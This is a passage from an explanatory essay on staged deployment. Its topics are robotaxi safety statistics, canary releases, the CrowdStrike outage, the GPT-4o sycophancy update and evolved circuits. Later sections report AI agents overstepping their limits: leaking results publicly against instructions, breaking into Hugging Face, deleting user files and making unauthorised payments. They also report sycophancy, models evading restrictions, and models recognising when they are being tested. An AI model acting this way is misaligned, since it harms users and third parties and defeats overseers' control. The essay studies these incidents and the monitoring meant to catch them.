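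A large commercial fleet accumulates miles much faster. By June 2026, Waymo had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, close to RAND's figure. But this does not complete the RAND test. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not to blame, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so this one counts too. That rate also covers rural roads, where there are more deaths per mile than in cities. Waymo drove most of its miles after opening to the public, so they could not have informed the decision to open.

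### Letting each stage justify the next

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini proposed a more modest goal in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety from Past Safe Operation* (2022). A company needs good reason to think that the next, slightly larger stage will pass without a serious failure. It does not have to prove at the outset that millions of cars will be safe for decades. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), they regard some such process as inevitable because any claim of safety made before deployment has a real chance of being wrong.

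Their method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, engineers assign a starting probability to every possible failure rate and update these probabilities as evidence comes in. They can rarely justify so many numbers, but they may be able to justify a single statement, such as 90% confidence that the design meets its target. The conservative method considers every set of starting probabilities that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable prediction.

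For a simple example, suppose engineers are 90% confident that their software has no fault that could cause a serious crash. If there is such a fault, they have no idea how often it would act, so call its chance of causing a crash q per mile. After n miles without a serious crash, the chance of driving another m miles safely is

P = [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ]

Let n and m both be one million miles. If the fault causes ten crashes per million miles, it would almost certainly have appeared already. If it causes one per hundred million, it will probably not appear in the next million either. The risk is highest in between, when q is about 0.72 crashes per million miles. A fault like that has a 49% chance of staying hidden for the first million miles, so a clean record lowers the probability that it exists only from 10% to about 5%. If it does exist, it has a 51% chance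 of causing a crash in the next million. The risk is therefore about 2.6%.

| Miles in the next stage, compared with safe miles so far | Chance of no serious crash is at least |
|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 99.6% |
| The same number | 97.4% |
| Ten times as many | 92.7% |

Before the first mile, the guarantee is only 90%, so the first stage should involve very few cars. Staging does not reduce the 10% chance that the software is faulty, but it makes a frequent fault likely to appear while the fleet is still small. The guarantee depends heavily on the starting confidence, which has to come from design analysis, simulation and tests with safety drivers. If the engineers can justify only 50% confidence at the start, the guarantee for a stage as long as all previous driving falls from 97.4% to 83%.

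Zhao and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference to RAND's question. They supposed that a company aims for cars 100 times safer than human drivers and is 90% confident of having succeeded. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability belongs to cars only slightly more dangerous than people, since these are the hardest to tell from safe ones. The odds that the cars are safe enough start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The safe miles therefore have to multiply the odds by 2.11:

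n = ln(2.11) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of RAND's figure. With only 10% starting confidence, the odds have to rise 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. The method can therefore save a lot of driving, but only for a company with strong grounds for confidence before it starts. Simulations and design reviews can hardly justify 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of that confidence could come from a simple backup system, such as one that only has to bring the car safely to a stop, because engineers can verify it more thoroughly than software that learns from data.

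### When the city or the software changes

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but Zhao and colleagues also worked out what happens when either changes. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, which is enough to support the claim there, and the company then moves it to a second city or installs a new version of its software.

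| Confidence that the new city or version is no more dangerous | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of just 1% requires 19 million miles of driving. With only 80% confidence that the new situation is no worse than the old one, the requirement exceeds the 69 million miles needed in the first city, even though that city had no earlier record. This is because the first city's calculation started from a stronger assumption, 90% confidence that the car had met its ambitious target. An assessor with direct evidence about the new city should use that as well.

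Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely through a city's winter and must now drive there in summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, because fewer of the situations the car meets involve rain, darkness or other hazards. After 200 summer driving situations without a failure, confidence that the car fails in fewer than one situation in 1,000 is at least 84.4%. Adding a record of 1,000 winter situations raises that minimum to 89.9%.

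In this example, 1,000 old situations provide about as much evidence as 120 new ones. More winter driving would add little, because it cannot test the assumption that summer is no worse. The example is also an easy case because the city and the software stay the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes for future work.

Salako and Muhammad likewise say that their results apply only between major changes to the software or its environment. They also found that vague records can make software look much safer than it is. For example, a safety monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. When one failure follows a very long clean run, ignoring the type of failure can reduce the further safe operation required to about a thousandth of what it would be if the type were considered.

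These results make it harder to interpret a total such as 271 million miles. Airliner makers keep their designs stable, so old flights remain informative about new aircraft. Robotaxi companies update their software often and keep moving into new places, so the total combines the records of many versions. It is still good evidence about the company's ability to build safe software, but weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

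### The Cruise accident

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. The software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. After stopping, the car tried to pull over, as its designers intended after a side impact, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

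Pulling over is normally sensible, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. Here it was dangerous because it was based on a wrong assessment of the situation. Even a poor human driver would probably have known that someone might be under the car.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software and estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had covered only a few million driverless miles, so its record could not have ruled out a fault that rare. At Waymo's present mileage, the same fault would have caused between 3 and 27 such crashes.

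Cruise's handling of the accident did it more damage. Its staff met regulators the next day but did not tell them that the car had dragged the pedestrian. They relied on a video to show it, but a poor internet connection probably kept some viewers from seeing that part. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal regulators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

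### School buses, dark traffic lights and closed lanes

American drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove past. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district recorded 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

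Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, which for software means a formal notice to regulators and an update. The company said it had already updated all the affected cars, more than 3,000, by mid-November. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards.

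Another problem arose when many cars needed help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. These requests piled up, and some cars blocked junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service. It later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, so the software could handle an individual junction, and tests at single junctions would not have revealed the backlog.

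The third difficulty came on freeways, where some cars drove into closed construction zones in May 2026. Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars in June after incidents in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Waymo paused freeway rides, made changes and resumed. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The next day a Waymo briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

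California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the ban will last until the company shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets and recalled all 4,488 of its cars before it had a permanent remedy. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents.

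On the same day, Waymo filed a second recall over how its cars behave at junctions where a person directs traffic. A car had followed an officer's directions, something then briefly hid the officer, and the car was involved in a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the software update for this problem on 6 November.

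Staged deployment worked fairly well on the freeways, because the problem was found without injuries and Waymo could withdraw quickly. But Waymo returned to the freeways before it had shown that its first repair worked, and its update for school buses may also have failed. After a repair, a company should go back to a smaller stage for the situation that caused the problem, and should decide beforehand how many times its cars must handle that situation correctly before it widens the service again. This matters more as the fleet grows. Claims Journal points to reports that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars. If freeway driving grew in proportion to the fleet, a fault that caused 11 incidents in 40 days would cause about 49 in the same time.

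### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo regularly publishes a comparison with human drivers, and the latest version covers five cities up to June 2026. Waymo counts crashes on trips without a human driver, regardless of fault, and compares them with an estimate of the crashes average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The crash numbers in this table were calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences.

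| Type of crash | Reduction | Waymo crashes, about | Expected with human drivers, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 3 | 58 |
| Any injury | 82% | 185 | 1,026 |
| Any airbag deployed | 82% | 78 | 435 |

Because there were only about three serious crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, but even the low end is a large improvement. The advantage has lasted as the service has grown. Waymo (2024) reported 73% fewer injury crashes and 84% fewer airbag crashes over 22 million miles, less than a tenth of the miles driven to date.

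The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted crashes serious enough to report to the police and found 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that Austin was the only one of the four cities where Waymo's rate was higher. Waymo did not open to the public in Austin until March 2025, so that result probably rests on few miles, but it is still a reason to check each new city separately.

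Critics question whether such comparisons are fair. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that crash data are easy to get for human drivers but much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars have driven only on urban roads the company had already mapped. Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets, so the comparison does not show how safe the cars are on freeways.

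None of these criticisms seems large enough to explain an 82% reduction in injury crashes. A more important limitation is that a crash rate leaves out dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. A car that passes a stopped school bus adds nothing to the count unless it hits a child. A low crash rate is therefore compatible with the school bus violations, and a regulator needs to track both.

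### Deploying under uncertainty and the consent of bystanders

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), the autonomous-vehicle safety specialists Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner accept that companies will have to launch before anyone has enough crash data to be confident the cars are safe. They argue that a company can do this responsibly if it has done a practicable amount of testing, engineers its product rigorously, has a strong safety culture and commits to learning from use. It may then launch with less confidence than traditional safety practice demands, but it must monitor its cars more strictly afterwards. The monitoring should cover warning signs as well as crashes, so driving past a stopped school bus would count as a failure even if no child was near.

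Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States. If robotaxis are safer, each year spent waiting for better proof also leads to deaths that they could have prevented.

The main ethical objection is that other road users have not agreed to take part. Unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, who consents and can leave, a pedestrian can avoid robotaxis only by staying off the streets, and gets none of the convenience that passengers pay for. Local governments often have little say either. In August 2023, less than two months before the Cruise accident, a state commission let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services in San Francisco despite objections from city officials. In 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused.

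Supporters can reply that nobody asks pedestrians to consent to learner drivers or new car models either, and that elected governments decide such matters for everyone. Bystanders also seem to benefit on average, since Quartz cites a 93% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians. This makes the objection weaker now than in the early years, when companies had little evidence that their cars were safer than human drivers. But an average benefit does not justify every risk that comes with it. Waymo could have accepted the Austin request, losing a few hours' business a day, and the children would have avoided a known hazard while its engineers tested the repair.

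If regulators consent on the public's behalf, they need accurate information and the power to stop a service. California's DMV used that power against Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026. Cruise's incomplete account of its accident was particularly harmful because it deprived regulators of facts they needed to decide whether the trial should continue.

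## Software and AI model releases: CrowdStrike and GPT-4o

A robotaxi company takes months to start service in a new city, but a software company can update millions of computers within an hour and usually undo the change almost as quickly. Some companies release new versions of a program many times a day. They limit the risk with a form of staged deployment called the canary release.

### How a canary release works

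In a canary release, engineers give a change to a small share of machines or users, watch what happens, and then widen the release or withdraw it. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners carried because poisonous gas affected the birds before it affected people. In Google's *Canarying Releases*, the machines that receive the change are the canary and the rest are the control.

In Google's worked example, a new version of a web service fails on 20% of requests. If engineers send it only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail instead of 20%. A rise that small barely shows on a graph of the whole service, so engineers have to compare the new version (the canary), which has a 20% error rate, with the old version (the control), which has an error rate of almost zero.

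The comparison depends on what engineers measure and when. Google recommends tracking no more than about a dozen measures, starting with those that indicate problems for users, such as failed requests and slow responses. Measures that vary for harmless reasons cause false alarms, and staff may start to ignore the whole process. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at a quiet hour can miss them.

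### What a small group can reveal

If a fault affects a share p of machines, the chance that it appears at least once among n machines is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Machines with the change | Fault on every machine | Fault on 1 in 1,000 | Fault on 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 100% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

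A canary release to 1,000 machines will catch a fault that hits every machine, but has only about a 1% chance of catching one that hits 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 300,000 machines for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault at least once. Missing it is tolerable if each failure does little harm, since the fault would affect only about ten machines in a million.

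Engineers also have to distinguish crashes caused by a change from ordinary ones. Suppose one machine in 1,000 crashes on a normal day, and a change doubles that rate. Among 1,000 canary machines, the expected number of crashes rises from one to two, but two or more machines would crash on about one day in four even without the change. Among 100,000 machines, the number rises from about 100 to about 200, which would almost never happen by chance.

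Canary releases can't catch harms that appear only after the rollout is complete. *Canary Release*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, suggests that a rollout should take minutes or hours. Suppose a company instead uses four two-day stages, and the change slowly corrupts files, but users first notice the damage after 90 days. Every user will have the change within eight days, nearly twelve weeks before the first complaint. Keeping a few machines on the old version for several months would help engineers trace the cause, but it would not reduce the number of people affected.

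### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose Falcon software monitors business computers for signs of attack. Falcon's sensor, the part that runs on each computer, works inside the core of Windows. From there, it can monitor almost everything, but an error can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updates its sensor. New program code goes first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between these releases, the company sends small files of detection rules, which tell the existing code what to look for. In July 2024 it had no staged rollout for these files.

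CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage through four steps:

1. In February 2024 a new version of the sensor introduced a type of rule for spotting attacks that abuse named pipes, a channel Windows programs use to exchange data. The rule's definition listed 21 pieces of information to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. In the tests and in the first rules of this type, the 21st field held a wildcard, which accepts anything. The sensor therefore never looked for the missing value.
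3. On 19 July the company released a rule that required something specific in the 21st field. An automatic validator compared the rule with the definition, which allowed 21 fields, and approved it.
4. Each sensor that received the rule tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. It read past the end of the list, reached an invalid memory address and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike sent out the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the file crashed about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services.

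The fault had been in customers' computers for nearly five months. The new type of rule passed a stress test on 5 March, and CrowdStrike released one rule that day and three more in April. All four worked, and the company cited this record as one reason it had trusted the July file. But the record was no evidence about a rule that used the 21st field, just as T2's successful batches were no evidence about a reactor without cooling. The validator also missed the problem, because it checked the new rule against a written definition rather than against the program that would read it.

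A canary release would easily have caught this fault, because every machine with a recent sensor that received the file crashed the next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1,000 machines and waited ten minutes, it would probably have crashed about 1,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Loading the file onto a single test computer with a real sensor would have revealed the fault before any customer received it.

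The company had good reason to release updates quickly, since attackers can exploit a new technique while customers wait for the rule that detects it. But a ten-minute stage reduces protection very little. The trade-off would be harder for a fault that takes days to appear.

The outage also shows that withdrawing a faulty update does not always undo the damage. Pulling the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed, and Microsoft had to publish instructions for repairing them by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage.

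CrowdStrike corrected the count to 21 and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of a list. This check is probably the most valuable repair to the code, because it also protects against similar mistakes that nobody has found yet. The company now tests each field with a specific value as well as a wildcard, and tests every new rule before release. It releases new rules to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, pausing at each stage to collect data. Customers can decide when and where to accept them.

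### Iterative deployment and GPT-2

A detection rule has a narrow job, but people can ask a chatbot almost anything, so its developer cannot list every behaviour to check. OpenAI cites this as a reason for "iterative deployment", which means releasing models in steps and learning from each step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that test conditions never perfectly match real use and that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. On this view, a developer should begin with limited, closely monitored use, keep the ability to pause, and turn each failure into a new test before giving more people access.

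OpenAI's first well-known staged release was GPT-2, a model that continued a text in a plausible style. In February 2019 the company published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one to produce disinformation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

These stages differed from a canary release because OpenAI increased the size of the model rather than the number of users. Anyone could download each version and keep it, so OpenAI could delay the next version but not withdraw earlier ones. Nine months without obvious misuse was weak evidence about harms that would take longer to organise or that nobody would trace to GPT-2. Still, the fears about this model turned out to be exaggerated, and the delay did little harm.

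### GPT-4o and the flattering update

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update got through four kinds of check.

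| Check before launch | Result | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No reason to block the launch | They concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes topics |
| Hands-on trials by expert staff | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off | They worried more about its tone and style |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | It measured approval |

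An A/B test gives two versions to different users and compares the results, so it works much like a canary release. OpenAI gave its encouraging A/B results more weight than the vague unease of a few testers, and later called this "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test would not have helped. With a hundred times as many users, OpenAI could have measured approval about ten times as precisely, but people often approve of flattery. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating to judge it in the A/B test, so any flaw in the ratings as a measure of quality would affect both the training and the test.

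The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Together they seem to have weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Merrow found a similar problem in chemical plants, where new combinations of proven steps lowered output.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained and posted examples. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, which ChatGPT gave. By Sunday OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong and had changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

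The withdrawal was fast only because the fault was obvious. If the model had flattered people a little less, the fault might have gone unnoticed for months while users made worse decisions. OpenAI also learned that it had not fully recognised how many users had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. This resembles the problems that appeared late in the factory von Hippel and Tyre studied, where people found uses for a machine that its designers could not have known about.

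After the episode, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when its metrics looked good. It also planned an extra stage in which volunteers could try some updates early. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's longer account to a good report on a system outage, though the fault in this case was in a chatbot's personality.

OpenAI has since tried to find such faults from ordinary conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsens, and then to work out whether ChatGPT caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to include a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet command to delete certain data, and ChatGPT supplied one that deleted whole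 rows without first asking what the user meant. Nobody had to specify this fault in advance, which makes the method a useful check on a model's effects. But it starts from unhappy users, so it would probably miss much of the harm from a model that keeps people happy by flattering them.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws to release to everyone. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that could use it to secure important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

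The purpose was partly to learn about the model and partly to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company had also learned that finding flaws was no longer the slowest step, because people could not check, report and repair them as fast as the model found them. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

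In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust results it would not publish in detail. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them, which supports part of Schneier's criticism. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, but outsiders therefore cannot check how much the restricted stage achieved. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the release to GPT-2's and notes that such warnings also attract publicity.

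Anthropic chose partner organisations that wanted to protect software, so their work could show what the model could do and where repairs got stuck, but very little about how criminals would try to misuse it. The safeguards on the June release were mainly for people whom Anthropic had kept out of the preview, so the preview could hardly have tested those safeguards. A head start also protects only the software that its owners repair before attackers have a comparable model.

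A hazard can reach the public even when the developer knows about it. In July 2026 users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files and databases without permission. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. A warning helps only if users read it and know how to protect themselves, for example by keeping backups where the model cannot reach them.

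### When the first stage is inside the company

Developers usually use a new model themselves before giving outsiders access. In 2026 OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work on a problem for hours or days without help. During this limited use, the model took unwanted actions that no existing test had revealed.

In one case OpenAI told the model to share some results only on the company's internal chat system, but the model also posted them on a public website. OpenAI quickly removed the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries in a public programming contest drew on its idea. The leak was harmless, but OpenAI could not undo it.

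OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to do better. It also added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can be harmful together. When engineers replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions, and the ones they missed were minor. OpenAI then restored limited access.

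This is iterative deployment working much as the company says it should. But the replay was a fairly easy test, because the engineers already knew what kind of failure to expect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised the pause but argued that OpenAI had mostly got better at catching a model that still tried to get around its restrictions. He thinks learning from deployment works if developers use it to find and fix the underlying problem, but is dangerous if they only patch each symptom. OpenAI can point to its training on instructions, and it reports that models which did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in use. But its published results on the monitor show how many bad actions the monitor caught, not how much less often the model attempted them.

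OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The next day it disclosed that, during internal security tests, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible. To find out what the models could do, OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than a public product would have, so the need for good data made the trial more dangerous, as it had at Castle Bravo.

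A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the relevant behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour, which supports Mowshowitz's point about underlying causes.

The incident is a strong reason not to treat public release as the first risky stage. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any trial, and a canary release to customers would not have protected it. OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted their internet access and put more computing power into monitoring. A developer can also divide internal use into stages, starting with few tasks and little access. This should help, provided the company sets conditions for each stage in advance and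 staff can stop the work if they see something odd. It helps less during training, the earliest stage, when the developer knows least about the model.

### Incident reports as a hazard catalogue

Other developers can learn from such failures only if someone records them. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first cases that OpenAI released under a new disclosure framework. By mid-October, the company's public list had 19 cases of agents (AI models that act on their own) doing things nobody had authorised. The cases dated from January to 6 October, and most happened in May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

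OpenAI often learned of these cases late. The four it added in October all happened in June, and it did not know about three of them until August or September. In one, on 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment without permission during testing. OpenAI discovered this in September, the same month it was rolling out the successor, GPT-6 Astra. A stage of a few weeks is too short if the developer needs two or three months to notice what went wrong. OpenAI now monitors all its training and testing for such behaviour, which should shorten the delay.

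Reporting is also voluntary. OpenAI at first said nothing publicly about agents that had taken over a German wiki, and later explained that the case was similar to ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Repeated failures are also informative, and the Good-Turing estimate does not work on a list that omits them. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary framework would be enough.

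METR, which evaluates AI models, has compiled a wider record. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 13 involving Mythos Preview and one involving the older Claude Opus 4.6. These counts depend on how closely Anthropic looked and how much it chose to publish, so they don't show that Mythos misbehaved 13 times as often. METR also found that many public descriptions were too brief to judge. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep detailed records for investigators, including the tools an agent used and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked.

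The written reasoning may become less useful. Fortune reports that in tests of Astra, OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning could reveal about misbehaviour. If that continues, developers will have to rely more on what agents do, and may understand a failure only after it has happened.

### Models that change after release

A canary group, the first users to receive a release, represents everyone else only if all copies of the software are the same and stay the same. This was true of CrowdStrike's file but is less true of a chatbot that remembers its users. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, which a test that starts every conversation with an empty memory would miss.

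The problem would be much greater with a model that kept learning from each user. After a few months there might be millions of slightly different versions, and a clean record for 1,000 of them would be weak evidence about the rest. The pre-release tests would have been run on a version that nobody was using any more.

Developers could reply that they control how much a model learns. They could save a copy at regular intervals, repeat the tests on a sample of the changed versions, and restore an earlier copy if something went wrong. They could also collect what the model learns and release it in batches, each with its own canary stage. These measures would probably work against faults that show up quickly in tests, though they would slow learning. They would work less well against gradual changes, such as growing flattery, unless someone measured them from the start. Some models also show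 signs of recognising when someone is testing them, so good test results are less reassuring and developers have another reason to monitor real use.

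## AI-designed circuits, code and viruses: what building them revealed

A computer can search through thousands of designs for a circuit, a program or a virus and keep the ones that score best. The chosen design may work without anyone knowing why, which makes it harder to predict how it could fail. The AI-designed drug rentosertib has to pass the same trials as any other drug, but most other AI-designed artifacts have no fixed sequence of tests to pass.

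### A circuit that relied on unconnected parts

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one (*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, 1997). The circuit had to output 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. It ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells software can reconfigure, and could use only 100 cells and no clock. Many people thought the task was impossible, because each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds and one cycle of the slower tone lasts about 200,000 times as long.

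1. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each string specified how to configure the 100 cells.
2. It loaded each configuration into the real chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones.
3. It kept the best configuration and bred 49 new ones, mostly from high scorers, with a few random changes.
4. It repeated this for 5,000 generations.

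At five seconds per test, 250,000 tests take about two weeks. After about 4,100 generations the best circuit made no visible errors.

At first, evolution had got stuck on circuits that copied their input to their output. These earned some points because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones. Thompson had to recalibrate the score so that these useless circuits earned nothing.

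Thompson found that only 32 cells in the final circuit mattered, and that some of them had no wired path to the output. Holding the output of one such cell constant badly degraded the circuit, although no other cell received that output. He suspected that the cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields. An engineer doing a failure mode and effects analysis from the wiring diagram would have concluded that a fault in that cell's output was harmless.

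Human designers avoid such surprises by dividing a circuit into parts and limiting how the parts can affect one another. Evolution worked without these limits, and Thompson thought this was why the evolved circuit needed so little silicon.

In this experiment Thompson tried the circuit only on another region of the same chip, though people often say it failed on other chips. Its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and a further 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit worked across the 10 °C range of temperatures that had occurred during evolution. It made occasional errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows.

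Every test had used real hardware, but always the same corner of one chip in one room. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He could safely learn from failures because no configuration could damage this type of chip.

### Wireless chips with layouts nobody can explain

In 2024 Emir Ali Karahan and colleagues at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras used AI to design antennas, filters and other parts of wireless chips. They specified the electromagnetic behaviour they wanted and left the layout to the computer.

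*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* explains the method. The researchers divided the surface of a chip into a grid of up to 25 by 25 squares, each either raised or lowered. That allows 2⁶²⁵ layouts, or about 10¹⁸⁸, far too many to try. They trained neural networks on simulated examples to predict how a layout would behave. The computer then generated 4,000 random layouts, kept those whose predicted behaviour was closest to the target, varied them to make 4,000 more, and repeated the process. Designing a chip 0.3 millimetres wide took about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

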